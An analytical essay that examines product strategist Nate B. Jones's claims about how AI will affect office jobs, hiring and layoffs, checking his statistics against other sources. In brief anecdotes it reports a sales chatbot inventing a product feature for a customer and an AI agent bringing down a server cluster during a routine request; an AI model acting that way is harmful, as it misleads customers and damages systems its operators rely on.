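# Nate B. Jones on AI, jobs and careers

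## Who Jones is and how he judges what AI will do to a job

Nate B. Jones is a product strategist and commentator who tells office workers and executives what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to their jobs and companies. He holds that AI will change nearly every office job within a few years without putting most office workers out of work, and that the gains will go to people who can direct AI systems and check their output. CXOTalk's *Nate B. Jones*, a guest biography on a site of executive interviews, traces his career from founding an e-commerce business to serving as Head of Product for Amazon Prime Video, and then to advising large companies, start-ups and banks. An earlier biography, in CXOTalk's *Inside the AI Arms Race*, describes the Prime Video work more narrowly, linking it to artwork that reached over 200 million viewers. Jones introduces himself on his podcast, *AI News &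 Strategy Daily with Nate B. Jones*, as "a 20-year product leader", and his experience is in building products rather than in labour economics.

Jones's largest outlet is TikTok, where he has over 450,000 followers by CXOTalk's count, and his YouTube channel has passed 300,000 subscribers. He also writes a Substack newsletter, signed only as Nate, with standard and executive paid tiers. In June 2026 he cut the newsletter from almost daily to three main pieces a week and promised paying readers a Slack workspace (*Why I'm moving this Substack from daily coverage to deeper weekly work*). He told readers in the comments that he would keep posting daily on TikTok and X. Much of what he sells is instruction in using AI, so his main advice to workers, to learn to use AI, also advertises his product. The advice may still be right, but it deserves closer scrutiny wherever the argument for it is easy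 to make.

### The task test

Jones gave his fullest answer to "is my job next?" in a 25 July 2025 video built around the twelve questions his followers ask most. Learning Library's *Assessing Your Job in the AI Revolution* is an automatic transcript of the video. In the newsletter version, *AI Careers*, Jones promised readers a way to work out how vulnerable their careers are to automation.

In Jones's method, the worker lists the job's tasks and estimates what percentage of them AI could take. The worker then lowers that estimate, because Jones thinks a job also includes what he calls glue work, the coordinating and relationship work that holds the tasks together, which a task list tends to leave out. Last, the worker imagines losing 30% of the tasks. If the freed time would make the worker more useful to the team's mission, the job is probably changing rather than disappearing. If little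 would be left to do, Jones thinks it is time to worry.

People who study automation commonly start from tasks, as Jones does. Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, does so in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, an interview with Lorica (2026). Many workers can also make the estimate from experience. In Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), the labour economist David Autor reckons that at least half of workers already use AI in their jobs, many of them without their employer's knowledge. Jones adds the discount and the closing question. He gives no number for the size of the discount or the point at which a job counts as hollow, and the 30% is only a thought experiment.

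His own example is customer success, the job of looking after a company's existing customers so that they stay and buy more. Suppose a customer success representative at a software firm works 40 hours a week. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Task | Hours a week | Share AI could take | Hours AI could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine questions | 12 | 75% | 9 |
| Writing follow-up emails and call notes | 8 | 75% | 6 |
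| Preparing reports on how customers use the product | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Calls about problems and renewals | 8 | 0% | 0 |
| Pressing colleagues for fixes, working with sales | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 45% | 18 |

Before any discount, AI could take over 18 hours, or 45% of the week. But somebody has to check the automatic replies and take over the conversations that go wrong, and the dull exchanges are often where a representative first notices that a customer is unhappy. If this reduces the 18 hours by a third, AI takes 12 hours, or 30% of the job. This representative already spends 14 hours on calls and on arguing for customers inside the firm, and could now spend 26. By Jones's test the job has improved. A colleague with the same title who handles only tickets, notes and reports would have no such work to move into, so losing 12 hours to AI would be a warning sign for that person.

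A worker can pass this test and still lose their job, because the task list doesn't determine what the firm will do with the time a whole team saves. If ten representatives each save 12 hours a week, they save 120 hours in total, and seven people could do the remaining 280 hours of work. The firm could give customers 120 more hours of attention or cut three jobs.

Jones covers part of this gap with a separate check on whether the company's leaders talk about AI with some nuance or only as a way to cut costs. He expects leaders who see only cost cuts to regret it, and cites the payments company Klarna, which handed customer service to AI and then partly reversed course. But he still advises their staff to look for another job, and to be clear that the reason is the leaders' attitude, not AI. For the ten-person team, the prediction depends mostly on this check. It is also harder to carry out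 than checking tasks, because workers see their task list every day but rarely see the budget discussion.

### Four forces and fifteen jobs

A week after the video, Jones applied his thinking to fifteen technology jobs in a long guide, Nate's *2026 Sneak Peek* (2025). The newsletter's index of 2025 posts lists the guide twice, in early August and late November. Learning Library's *AI Execution* is a transcript of a video version from 1 August. Jones bases his verdicts on four forces, each of which he expects to create work.

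One is cheaper execution. Managers now expect a product manager to handle twice as many projects and an engineer to ship twice as much code. On its own, this removes work, and Jones passes over it as the part everyone has read about. In his entry on sales engineers, who adapt software to particular customers, he describes how cheaper execution can also add work. Product managers used to refuse most custom requests because code was expensive. When code is cheap, the firm can agree to more of them, and it needs people who know what it can reliably deliver.

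Jones finds distrust of AI output the most interesting force because it grows out of the speed, as faster work means more faulty work. He describes a saleswoman whose chatbot made up a product feature and described it to a customer, leaving the company with a promise that no person had made. Engineers have the same problem with "vibe-coded" software, which people produce by telling an AI system what they want and barely reading the result. Someone has to find the errors and fix the security holes.

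The computing costs of running AI at scale are high and rising, so an engineer who can cut them may save an employer many times the engineer's salary. The remaining force is poor interaction between people and AI, which Jones calls a boundary crisis. When a user complains that the system is "hallucinating", the answer could be wrong, missing, incomplete or too long, and it takes a technically skilled person to find out which. Designers then have to build products that cause less of this confusion.

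All four rest on the same reasoning: AI creates problems, and "people get paid to solve problems". The last step is weak, because a problem creates demand for a solution, which need not come from a person. Jones himself gave a counterexample in May 2026, describing a data-export job that stalled overnight at OpenAI (Nate, 2026). An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, searched several internal systems, found a small bug several layers down and had the job finished by morning without an engineer stepping in. In the same post, another agent handling a routine request brought down a cluster of servers that carried data between programs, so AI was still causing the kind of problems he had predicted, although it had begun to solve some of them.

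Jones also does not estimate how the amount of new work compares with the old. His guide, published in August 2025, ends with a projection that 97 million new roles may emerge "by 2025", for a net gain of 12 million.

For most of the jobs he covers, Jones looks for what he calls the heart of the role and asks whether AI threatens it. In software engineering, the heart is designing durable systems that can grow. He tells young people not to run from the field, because vast amounts of careless AI-written code will need repair, and he worries less about a shortage of jobs than about a shortage of people who understand the fundamentals. The introduction to the same guide describes entry-level coding tasks as vanishing "overnight", which doesn't quite match this advice. In customer success, the heart is the relationship with the customer, so he expects the job to survive even as AI takes over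 the tickets. For project managers, it is accountability. AI can draft the plan, write the updates and book the meetings, but a person still answers for the deadline and the budget.

Jones gives data scientists one of his most favorable outlooks. Companies have huge amounts of data to prepare for AI, and he considers the work too creative to automate easily, though he also reports that automated tools are turning traditional model-building into a commodity. Quality assurance testers, who check software before release, have to change how they work. An AI product can answer the same question differently on different days, so testing before launch proves little, and testers must keep monitoring the product after launch. Jones thinks these jobs will exist but doubts that the testers he knows are ready for them. Of the fifteen jobs, only senior managers and directors get a clearly poor outlook.

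One of these verdicts has some outside support. According to SuperDataScience's *PT968 Transcript*, a podcast episode from early 2026, employment of American project managers has risen by around 30%. The figure is second-hand, and it cannot show that accountability is the reason. The same episode reports falls of 13% among insurance claims clerks and 20% among secretaries and administrative assistants, and reports that only routine back-office work has really shrunk. Jones's guide covers fifteen technology jobs and none of these occupations, so it was always likely to be hopeful.

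The idea of a job's heart is hard to test, because when AI takes over a task, one can always conclude that the task was never the heart of the job. Answering tickets once filled much of the customer success week, but in the guide it is now the part to let go. To be testable, the verdicts would need to name in advance something that AI will not do by a given date.

Jones also lists new roles he expects to form. Agent-fleet orchestrators would route work among many AI agents and settle conflicts between them. Context-supply-chain managers would keep the documents a company feeds to its AI systems current and in order. Carbon-aware schedulers would time the training of AI models for hours when the electricity grid is cleaner, and red-team psychologists would try to manipulate AI systems to find their weaknesses. Jones announces twelve roles but lists one twice, so there are eleven.

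Jones's timing for these roles varies between the written guide and the video. The guide puts agent-fleet orchestration on "next quarter's org chart". In the video, as Learning Library records it, he offers the same list to people looking five or ten years ahead. His pay figures are also loose. He puts the salary premium for AI proficiency at about 28% and says in the same sentence that people with AI skills earn about 21% more than their peers, while a report on his reading list has 56% in its title. His list of roles is best read as a set of informed guesses about where problems will turn up, and his pay figures are best read as advertising.

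### The work he calls durable

Jones's verdicts rest on a more general claim about what AI cannot take. In the July 2025 video, he recommends work that depends on trust, on wide and fast-changing context, on handling ambiguity, and on delivering results under legal liability. He argues that AI works on tokens, the small units a language model breaks text into, and that trust and context do not reduce to tokens. "AI can't eat it if it can't ingest it," he says in the Learning Library transcript. He adds that trust in business will never go to AI.

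Context has held up worst, and the best evidence is Jones's own work. His main subject by 2026, according to CXOTalk, was what he calls the harness: the context, memory, saved procedures, permissions and checks that a company builds around an AI model. A harness turns what employees know about their company into something a model can use. Jones still insists that companies need to build one. In remarks from August 2026, collected in Buteau's *Lessons from Nate B. Jones*, he says that a company cannot expect magic from "a raw LLM", a language model with nothing around it. So there is work for people in assembling the context, but once they have done it, the context is no longer only in their heads and protects them less.

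Ambiguity is harder to judge. In July 2025 Jones complained that models had become more capable but no better at handling ambiguous situations, and perhaps worse. Ten months later he described giving an agent a project scattered across meeting transcripts, budgets, old drafts and rival versions of one plan. He had it list the files and separate the current from the outdated before it wrote anything. A year earlier, he wrote, this way of working "was not really available". He also reported agents that run for hours on one request and return something close to a finished product, and agents have improved further since. But in the file-sorting case Jones still decided what the project was for, that the agent should not draft yet, and which sources to rely on. He calls this skill problem framing. In this example a person was still needed for that, but not for sorting the files, which might have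 taken a junior analyst a week.

Jones's main evidence on trust is an anecdote about Thor, a funny and helpful Amazon representative whom no chatbot has matched for him. The anecdote compares service in 2025. How far people will trust a machine depends on what they get used to as well as on what it can do, so nobody can know that "never" is right. Jones concedes in the same passage that AI will become more personable.

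Liability is his strongest case because it does not depend on a limit to AI's ability. A robot cannot face a lawsuit as a surgeon can, so a hospital needs a responsible human until the law changes, however skilled the robot becomes. But the rule does not guarantee any particular number of surgeons. If AI does more of the work, one accountable person can sign for more of it, which is roughly what Jones predicts for directors.

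Jones also takes a harsher view in *The 3-Layer Framework That Predicts Which Jobs AI Will (and Won't) Replace*, where he describes drafting, analysis and coding as "tokenizable cognition" whose value is falling toward zero, and regards local plumbers and electricians as largely safe. This is hard to reconcile with his optimistic entries for engineers and data scientists. Both views can be right only if those jobs involve enough judgment and responsibility to keep as many people employed once drafting, analysis and coding cost almost nothing.

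### His timeline, and whom to plan for

When asked in July 2025 when the cuts would come, Jones said that experts disagree, but told viewers to assume significant disruption to every white-collar role within two to three years, or by mid-2027 to mid-2028. He expected some layoffs, and more chaos in 2026 and 2027, but not mass layoffs across those roles, which he saw no sign of in the data. He prefers to compare the change to the steam engine or the internet, compressed into a few years, rather than to a collapse with 30% to 50% unemployment. Jones (2026) maintained this view in the notes to a podcast episode, writing that "AI isn't replacing labor yet." Employment figures could show that his forecast about layoffs was wrong. His forecast about disruption would be hard to disprove because he never defines disruption, and giving every worker a new software tool might count.

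The pessimists tend to name 2027 or 2028, so the world will soon know whether they are right. Until then, Jones advises workers to plan for them to be wrong, advice that he says often surprises people. New skills will be useful if the pessimists are wrong, and if they are right, in the words of the Learning Library transcript, "it doesn't matter", so the worker has lost nothing by learning.

This has the form of what decision theorists call a dominance argument. One option does better in one possible future and no worse in the other, so a person can choose it without knowing the odds. The argument works only if nothing a worker does now would matter in the bad future, but several things would. Someone who has paid off debts and saved a year's expenses is far better placed in a collapse than someone who spent the money on courses. So is someone who has retrained as an electrician, a trade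 that Jones himself ranks among the safe ones. Even skills would matter, because unemployment of 30% to 50% leaves at least half the workforce in jobs, and skills would affect who was in that half.

The argument also leaves out the case that should worry an individual most, in which the pessimists are wrong about the economy and the worker loses a job anyway. Jones expects some layoffs, and savings help a laid-off worker whichever forecast comes true. His advice to learn still holds, because he suggests only four hours a week for a month, which leaves time and money for other precautions. But it doesn't follow that a worker can ignore the pessimists. A person who gives them a one-in-ten chance of being right has reason to build up some savings and think twice about a large mortgage, and can learn to use AI in the same month.

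## Entry-level hiring, the split job market and his advice to job seekers

Jones's task test works for people who already have a job, but graduates looking for their first one have no tasks to list. Jones agrees with them that the market is terrible. In a video probably from 2025, transcribed in Learning Library's *AI Reshapes Junior vs Senior Jobs*, he says AI is part of the problem, but he thinks the root cause is that employers can no longer tell which juniors are worth hiring.

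### The lost hiring signal

A company that hires a junior is betting that the newcomer will become a capable senior fairly soon. Jones, who has hired interns and juniors for years, says managers had better evidence for that bet three to five years ago. Now everyone submits a perfect résumé, recruiters use AI to read the résumés and often to hold the first interviews, and nobody feels sure that a particular engineer or marketer will succeed.

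Here is an invented example of how this could close off jobs. Suppose a junior costs a firm $100,000 to train, and one applicant in five will grow into a senior worth $300,000 to it. If half of a manager's hires become such seniors, the firm gains an average of $50,000 per hire. If the manager picks at random, the firm loses an average of $40,000 per hire and stops hiring juniors, even though AI has not taken over any of their work.

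Jones also knows of companies that skip juniors on purpose because they expect seniors with AI agents to cover the work. He treats these as a few cases, but they may be more common. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, studied American and British job postings that ask for AI skills. Between January 2024 and January 2026 these postings grew by 57%, but the entry-level ones fell by 12%. In Britain the entry-level posts took 30 days to fill, against 51 for managers and 63 for executives. If employers were interviewing juniors and failing to decide, the junior posts would probably stay open longest. KPMG concludes that candidates are available and that organisations are pulling back, partly because AI now does much of the drafting, research and analysis that juniors used to do. Jones could answer that a manager who has given up on telling juniors apart never posts the job. The data can't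 rule that out, but they give no particular reason to prefer his explanation to KPMG's simpler one.

### Why hire juniors anyway

Jones calls relying on seniors and agents a real strategy, but a short-term one. He puts the average stay in a technology job at two to two and a half years. At two and a half years, a firm with ten senior posts has to fill about four every year, each time with someone who knows the business and can manage agents. He asks hiring managers to be honest about whether they could do without a junior if the senior left. Some companies he knows now waive their experience requirements for juniors who can prove they are good with AI.

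But most seniors who leave a firm go to another, which can hire them already trained. Short stays also make training a worse investment, since a junior may leave just as it starts to pay off. Each company therefore does best if its competitors do the training, and if they all reason this way, the industry runs short of seniors. Jones has shown that the industry needs juniors, but not that a given company will profit by hiring one. He does describe a real drain on the supply of seniors, from engineers and product managers who would rather take up woodworking or open a coffee shop than learn AI. The Linux Foundation's *State of Tech Talent Europe 2026* (2026) also warns of a possible shortage of experienced staff later, after finding a small net negative effect of 3% on entry-level technical hiring. It reports that 23% of new staff leave within six months, so an employer's reluctance to pay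 for training is understandable.

Some viewers tell Jones that all this is "bunk", because in two years AI will be so good that companies won't need senior staff either. He replies that "people take care of people", and that Klarna retreated from AI-only customer service because customers did not feel cared for. He expects that to be just as true in two years.

At most, the reply shows that some customers will still want to deal with a person. That helps a customer service representative more than an engineer who maintains a billing system and never meets a customer. The reply also doesn't show how many people a firm will need, since a company could provide a person for every customer who asks for one and still employ only a tenth of its former staff.

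In the same video, Jones gives a better answer, which he calls smart redundancy. No firm knows whether AI will be able to replace its seniors in two years. A firm that hires a junior will have wasted a salary if AI can, but a firm that hires none may have an important post that nobody inside the company can fill if AI can't. This argument for hiring juniors as insurance works even for a manager who thinks the viewers are probably right. But a firm can insure itself with a few juniors, perhaps far fewer than it used to hire.

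### The K-shaped market

In March 2026, Jones said in *I Analyzed Hundreds of AI Job Postings* that there were "essentially infinite AI jobs". He expected disbelief from people who had applied for hundreds of them, and argued that the job market is K-shaped, with one arm rising and the other flat or falling. He put generalist product managers, standard software engineers and conventional business analysts on the lower arm, and people who design, build, operate and manage AI systems on the upper arm.

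Other data point to a split job market. HR Dive (2026) reports that the careers site Dice analyzed 7 million American technology job postings. In the first quarter of 2026, postings with AI in the job title were up 173% from a year earlier, while software development postings were down 22%. KPMG reports 57% growth in postings that list AI skills, compared with 2.4% for all others.

But part of the rise is relabelling. In Dice's data, the share of technology postings that mention at least one AI skill went from 15% in January 2024 to 73% in May 2026. Employers can hardly have redesigned most technology jobs in that time, so many of these postings must be for existing kinds of jobs with a mention of AI added. Jones himself complains about product manager postings that "say AI" when the employers don't mean it. He also says that employers who don't understand AI advertise jobs to learn from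 the candidates what they need. In *Your AI credentials don't matter. Your artifacts do*, the newsletter post that accompanied the video, he estimates that "a meaningful percentage" of AI postings are not real. If he is right, any count of AI postings overstates demand, including the counts that support his argument.

His case for "infinite" is that every company he works with has an uncapped budget for AI talent, but companies that seek out an AI strategist are an unusual sample. In Fortune's *As AI creates more entrepreneurs and a skills mismatch* (2026), the economist Ed Yardeni notes that hiring stayed muted while job openings surged, perhaps because the openings are so specialised. The World Economic Forum (2026), using LinkedIn data, counts 1.3 million new AI roles, while overall hiring is still nearly 20% below its pre-pandemic level. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,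 finds that jobs developing AI systems make up less than 1% of American employment. CSET leaves out many of the operations and product jobs that Jones has in mind, so the high-demand side of his split market is larger than that, but it is still a small part of the labour market.

Graduates face a worse market than the K suggests, because entry-level postings fell even among jobs that call for AI skills. In Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), the most common reason British organisations gave for struggling to fill AI posts was a lack of work experience, at 31%, just ahead of weak technical skills. Graduates can't get work experience from a course, as they can technical skills.

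### Where his numbers come from

In the same post, Jones launched Nate's Network, a service that matches vetted AI workers with employers, and he pointed viewers of the video to his job board. He gains if workers and employers believe that AI talent is scarce and hard to find, which is a good reason to check his figures. He says there are 1.6 million AI jobs and about half a million qualified applicants, or 3.2 jobs per applicant, and that an AI job takes 142 days to fill. He attributes the job and applicant counts to a survey by ManpowerGroup, a staffing company.

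The survey exists, but it doesn't include the figures. ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Shortage Reaches Turning Point as AI Skills Claim Top Spot* (2026) reports that 72% of some 39,000 employers had difficulty filling jobs, slightly fewer than the year before. As Jones says, AI skills top the list of what employers cannot find, but only narrowly, with 20% of employers naming AI model and application development and 19% naming engineering. The announcement doesn't give the number of AI jobs or applicants, or how long it takes to fill a post. The results page, ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Shortage* (2026), gives percentages by country, industry and company size.

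Other websites credit the figures to Second Talent, a company that recruits software engineers. JobsPikr's *Talent Scarcity in 2026* (2026) and AI Tech Connect's *The AI Talent Gap* (2026) both do so, and put the number of candidates at 518,000. *The AI Job Market Split in Two* (2026), a summary of Jones's video under an earlier title, credits a different company, BitTalent, and puts the number of jobs at 1.66 million. Dividing 1.66 million by 518,000 gives 3.2, so the well-known ratio was probably calculated from these two counts rather than measured separately. Li, Second Talent's co-founder, has since written in *AI Talent Shortage* (2026) that no single global number exists and that "anyone quoting one is guessing".

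CSET's report contains two numbers similar to Jones's, about 1.6 million postings and 519,000 workers, but they don't confirm his. The postings are all those for AI development jobs in the United States since 2010, and the workers already have jobs.

According to *The AI Job Market Split in Two*, several LinkedIn and industry analyses agree with the 142-day figure and put standard development jobs at about 52 days, though the summary doesn't name the analyses. KPMG reports much shorter times, as does the recruitment company Randstad, whose figures appear in ITPro's *The biggest barrier to growth is not access to technology*.

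| Job | Days to fill | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI role | 142 | Jones |
| Process automation specialist, Italy | 90 | ITPro |
| Executive with AI skills, UK | 63 | KPMG |
| Advanced AI infrastructure role, UK | 54 | ITPro |
| Advanced AI infrastructure role, US | 53 | ITPro |
| Manager with AI skills, UK | 51 | KPMG |
| Standard IT role | 38 | ITPro |
| Entry-level role with AI skills, UK | 30 | KPMG |

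Specialised AI jobs take longer to fill than ordinary ones. Li suggests that employers cause part of the delay by advertising for an "AI engineer" and then interviewing for four different jobs at once. That could also explain why some managers told Jones they had interviewed hundreds of people for one post without filling it.

### Seven skills from the job postings

Jones's list of skills is more reliable than his statistics. He read hundreds of job postings from Anthropic, Robinhood, Upwork and others and looked for what they had in common. One of his examples, an AI agent that answers customer support requests, illustrates most of the skills.

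The work starts with precise specification. An agent told only to "improve customer support" has to guess what that means. A precise specification lists the tasks it should handle, such as password resets, order status and returns. It also defines how to measure a customer's mood, sets when a person takes over, and requires the agent to log a reason for each handoff. Jones thinks technical writers and lawyers already have much of this skill.

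Evaluation is the skill Jones found most often in the postings. It involves writing tests that show whether an agent's answers are good enough, including in unusual cases. Jones borrows a standard from Anthropic's engineers, that a test is good if two engineers would independently agree on whether an answer passes. Evaluation depends on a habit of distrusting fluent answers, because AI is often wrong without the hesitation people show when they are unsure.

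A large job needs splitting among several agents. Usually a planning agent keeps the task list and assigns tasks to the others, and the worker has to define each task and handover. Project managers do something similar, but agents often can't make sense of a vague assignment the way a human team can.

Jones wants workers to recognise six ways in which agents fail. Output gets worse in long sessions, or the agent loses track of its instructions. It may accept false data and build on it, or choose the wrong tool. One agent's mistake can spread to the others. He considers the sixth, silent failure, the most dangerous because the result looks right. In his example, an agent recommends brown leather boots and the product data match, but the customer receives blue ones because of a warehouse mix-up.

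Trust and security design means deciding what an AI agent may do without asking. In Jones's description, the worker considers how much harm an error would cause, whether anyone could undo it, how often the action happens and whether anyone can check the result. A customer support agent might send order updates by itself but need approval for a large refund, because the money may be impossible to recover once sent.

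Someone also has to organise the context, which is the information the agents draw on. This person decides what is always available and what an agent fetches only for a particular task, and removes old or contradictory documents. Jones compares the job to building a library catalogue and thinks librarians would be good at it.

The last skill is working out whether the agent is worth its cost in tokens, which Jones calls high school maths at a senior engineer's pay. Suppose a job uses 100 million tokens and, to invent some prices, a top model costs $10 per million tokens and a cheap one $1. The job costs $1,000 if the top model does all of it, but $280 if the cheap model does all but the hardest fifth. If the agent saves ten hours of staff time at $50 an hour, or $500, only the mixed version pays for itself.

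Jones doesn't say how often each skill appeared. The employers he names are mostly technology companies, so the list may fit a hospital or a law firm less well. The list also differs a good deal from what he emphasised a year earlier. The post titles in Nate's *Sitemap* (2025) include many guides to prompting and one to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In another title, he calls good taste "the universal AI skill". In March 2026 he wrote that "taste is not a skill", though the seven things underneath it are. Evaluation and context already had guides in 2025, so the main change is from getting good answers out of a model to managing agents.

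He tells workers they can bet on these seven skills because they follow from how AI works. Even an agent ten times better, he argues, would need instructions and a check at the end. This is convincing for evaluation, since somebody has to decide what counts as good enough, although AI can run more and more of the tests. Precise specification looks less safe, because its value depends on agents being bad at inferring what instructions leave out, and developers have every reason to fix that. The notes to a later episode, on the podcast page for *AI Made Every Company 10x More Productive*, already describe Jones moving from prompt engineering to "collaborative task definition".

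### What he tells job seekers

Jones advises juniors to become "one of one", the person whose name comes up for one narrow specialty. He describes a job seeker who had experience in sales enablement (equipping salespeople to sell) and a record of working independently. The job seeker sent employers custom videos about that combination and did well. The strongest specialties combine knowledge of a field with AI skills. He says polishing a cover letter or collecting LinkedIn contacts won't help much because everyone else is doing it.

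Finding a specialty is sensible for an individual, but it mostly changes who gets the job. If ten graduates compete for one opening and all ten specialize, nine still won't get it. A specialty adds a job only when it lets someone do work that an employer would not otherwise have paid for.

Jones wants people to prove their skill with work artifacts, such as a working program or a documented decision, instead of credentials. He isn't entirely consistent about credentials. In the title of his March post he says they don't matter, but in the video he predicts that everyone will need Anthropic's new Claude Certified Architect certificate.

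By April he had concluded that artifacts have the same weakness as résumés. In *Your Comprehension Is Worth More Than Your Output Now* (2026), he argues that finished work used to be evidence of expertise because it was hard to produce, but AI has made it easy. Employers therefore need to see whether applicants understand the work. According to *Comprehension Beats AI Generation in Job Market*, a summary of his argument, he thinks one fully understood project teaches more than ten that someone generated with AI and barely read. He also worries that juniors are losing the routine tickets and tests that used to teach them how a company works.

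His remedy is to attach a short explanation to every project. *Nobody Knows What You're Worth Anymore* (2026), another summary, lists four questions the explanation should answer: what the work does and doesn't do, what the alternatives were, where it is fragile, and what its maker learned. The exercise is useful, but a chatbot can answer all four questions in seconds, so the explanation proves little until the applicant has to defend it to an interviewer without help. Jones seems to accept this, since he also recommends whiteboard-style conversations to reveal judgment.

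Small paid jobs, which Jones calls microtransactions, make better evidence. *AI Breaks Traditional Value Signals, Demanding New Proof* describes them as short pieces of work that show someone was willing to pay. For example, a graduate might build a booking tool for the founder of a small company and be able to name a customer who uses it. Such work is harder to fake than a portfolio, and it begins to supply the work experience that employers say is missing. Of his suggestions, this is probably the one a graduate should try first.

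He advises doing as much of this as possible in public, and in April he launched TalentBoard, a site where people can display projects and explain them. *Nobody Knows What You're Worth Anymore* estimates that a quarter or more of the accompanying video promotes the site. In Nate's *Executive Briefing*, from May 2026, Jones offers a personal website or a packet of documents for interviews as alternatives to TalentBoard.

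The briefing is for people further on in their careers, whose best work is often a decision they can't show anyone. He suggests they write up the situation, the decision, the risk and what changed, leaving out whatever is confidential. In another post that month, listed in Nate's *Future of Work* under the headline "55-75% of your week is on thin ice", he tells mid-career workers to sort their work into theatre, commodity and what is really theirs. A written case can help a good manager who interviews badly. But a new employer has few ways to check it without the confidential details, and may still have to phone someone who was there.

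## Why companies cut staff, and what he tells managers

Jones tells workers to watch how their company's leaders talk about AI, but he often doesn't believe the reasons leaders give for layoffs. His main example is Amazon, his former employer, which announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. He thinks that Amazon wanted the money for data centres and chips, and that AI was not yet doing the work of the people whose jobs were cut.

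### Amazon's 30,000 job cuts

In his October video, transcribed in Learning Library's *Amazon Layoffs Driven by AWS AI Competition*, Jones begins with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business that earns most of Amazon's profit. Its growth had slowed to about 18% a year while Microsoft and Google were winning customers with AI. To catch up, AWS needed huge numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), the expensive chips that run AI models. Amazon had to save elsewhere because investors value its profit margins, and Jones saw salaries as the obvious place. He doubted that Amazon had automated the work, because he remembered its internal processes as "all duct tape". He also noted that Amazon cut jobs at its film studio, MGM, which was unlikely to be the first place it tried its best automation.

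In January, Nate wrote in *The real reason Amazon cut 30,000 people* that Amazon's quarterly free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after it pays for buildings and equipment, had fallen to minus $4.8 billion just as capital spending reached $125 billion. But Amazon (2025) reported that the $4.8 billion outflow was over nine months, not one quarter. The $125 billion was management's forecast for the whole of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Amazon (2026) reported positive free cash flow in its full-year results. Later, in its October results, Amazon (2026) reported a large outflow, mainly because of spending on AI.

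| Period | Amazon's free cash flow |
|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | −$4.8 billion |
| July to September 2025 | +$1.3 billion |
| October to December 2025 | +$16.0 billion |
| All of 2025 | +$11.2 billion |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | −$42.4 billion |

The savings are also small compared with the spending. Jones (2026), in *The $125 Billion Secret*, estimates them at $6 billion, assuming 30,000 people at $200,000 each, according to Cognitive Notes (2026), a summary of the episode. That is less than 5% of $125 billion. In July 2026 Amazon raised its capital spending plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), an increase of more than three times the salary savings. Amazon could also borrow, and took on nearly $15 billion of long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025. After the October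 cuts, Gergely raised the same objection to explanations like Jones's in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. He estimated that the cuts would save $2 billion to $4 billion, less than half the cost of a single Amazon computing project.

Amazon was much shorter of cash in late 2026, but two rounds of job cuts that autumn each affected fewer than 1,000 people (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*; Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). One would expect large cuts then if the company had cut jobs mainly to find cash.

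Jones's argument works better for profits than for cash. A company spreads the cost of a data centre over several years as depreciation, rather than subtracting it all from profit in the year it builds one. Amazon's depreciation, in a line that also includes leases and film content, rose by $13 billion in 2025, and saving $6 billion a year in salaries would offset nearly half of that. This would protect Amazon's overall margin but do little for the AWS margin that Jones emphasises, because laying off film studio staff doesn't lower the costs of AWS.

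Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a different reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* that he told investors the October cuts were about culture and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He said years of fast growth had left too many layers of management. In its January memo to staff, Amazon (2026) again said it aimed to reduce layers and bureaucracy. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the October cuts mostly affected middle managers, but Gergely cites figures for 2,300 of those laid off, all in Washington State, showing that only 20% were managers and 25% were software engineers. Removing layers therefore explains only part of the cuts there.

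Jones is probably right that AI had not taken over these jobs, since Jassy said much the same. The evidence that Amazon needed the salaries to buy chips is much weaker.

### Whether cutting staff shows a lack of ambition

Jones is harsher about companies that do become more productive and then cut staff. He says they are "telling on themselves", in the words of a 2026 episode title, because they can't think of anything better to do with the time they save. He cites Jevons' paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use. As work gets cheaper to carry out, he argues, projects that used to cost too much become worth doing. A finance chief can approve experiments that would once have looked wasteful, and experts in other fields can build software without waiting for a programmer.

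His example is Whoop, which makes a wearable health tracker. In March 2026 Whoop announced more than 600 new roles, and its founder, Will Ahmed, said that while other companies debated whether to hire or invest in AI, "we are doing both". Whoop had almost 800 employees at the time, according to Athletech News, which counted nearly 400 new hires later in the year.

But Whoop had other reasons to grow. Built In's *WHOOP Secures $575M Series G at $10.1B Valuation* reports that it had 2.5 million members and had just raised $575 million. It cut 15% of its staff in an earlier downturn and blamed the economy, according to Front Office Sports' *Fitness Company WHOOP Slashes Workforce By 15%*. Its hiring seems to follow its customers and funding, and a company with fewer customers or less funding might use the same AI tools to cut staff.

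Jones's argument depends on demand for more work, and an invented example shows how much. Suppose 100 people each complete one project a year at a cost of $100,000, and their firm turns down any project worth less than that. AI then doubles what each person can do, so a project costs $50,000 and the firm would now accept one worth $80,000. To keep all 100 people, the firm has to find another 100 projects worth more than $50,000 each. If it finds only 30, it needs 65 people. The title of Jones's episode refers to companies becoming ten times more productive, and at that level the firm would need 1,000 projects a year to keep everyone.

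When wages are only part of a project's cost, demand has to grow even more for each percentage drop in cost. If half the cost is materials and computing, doubling productivity makes a project only 25% cheaper, but the firm still needs twice as many projects to keep everyone.

Software companies with long lists of postponed features may find that many extra projects. A payroll department won't, because the firm will still pay its staff once a month however cheap payroll processing becomes, and an insurer doesn't receive more claims by handling them faster. Other firms have plenty of ideas but lack customers, factory space or regulatory approval. If AI agents can do the extra projects with little supervision, a firm could also be very ambitious without keeping its staff. Jones himself describes Amazon as cutting jobs while spending more on capital than any other company in the world.

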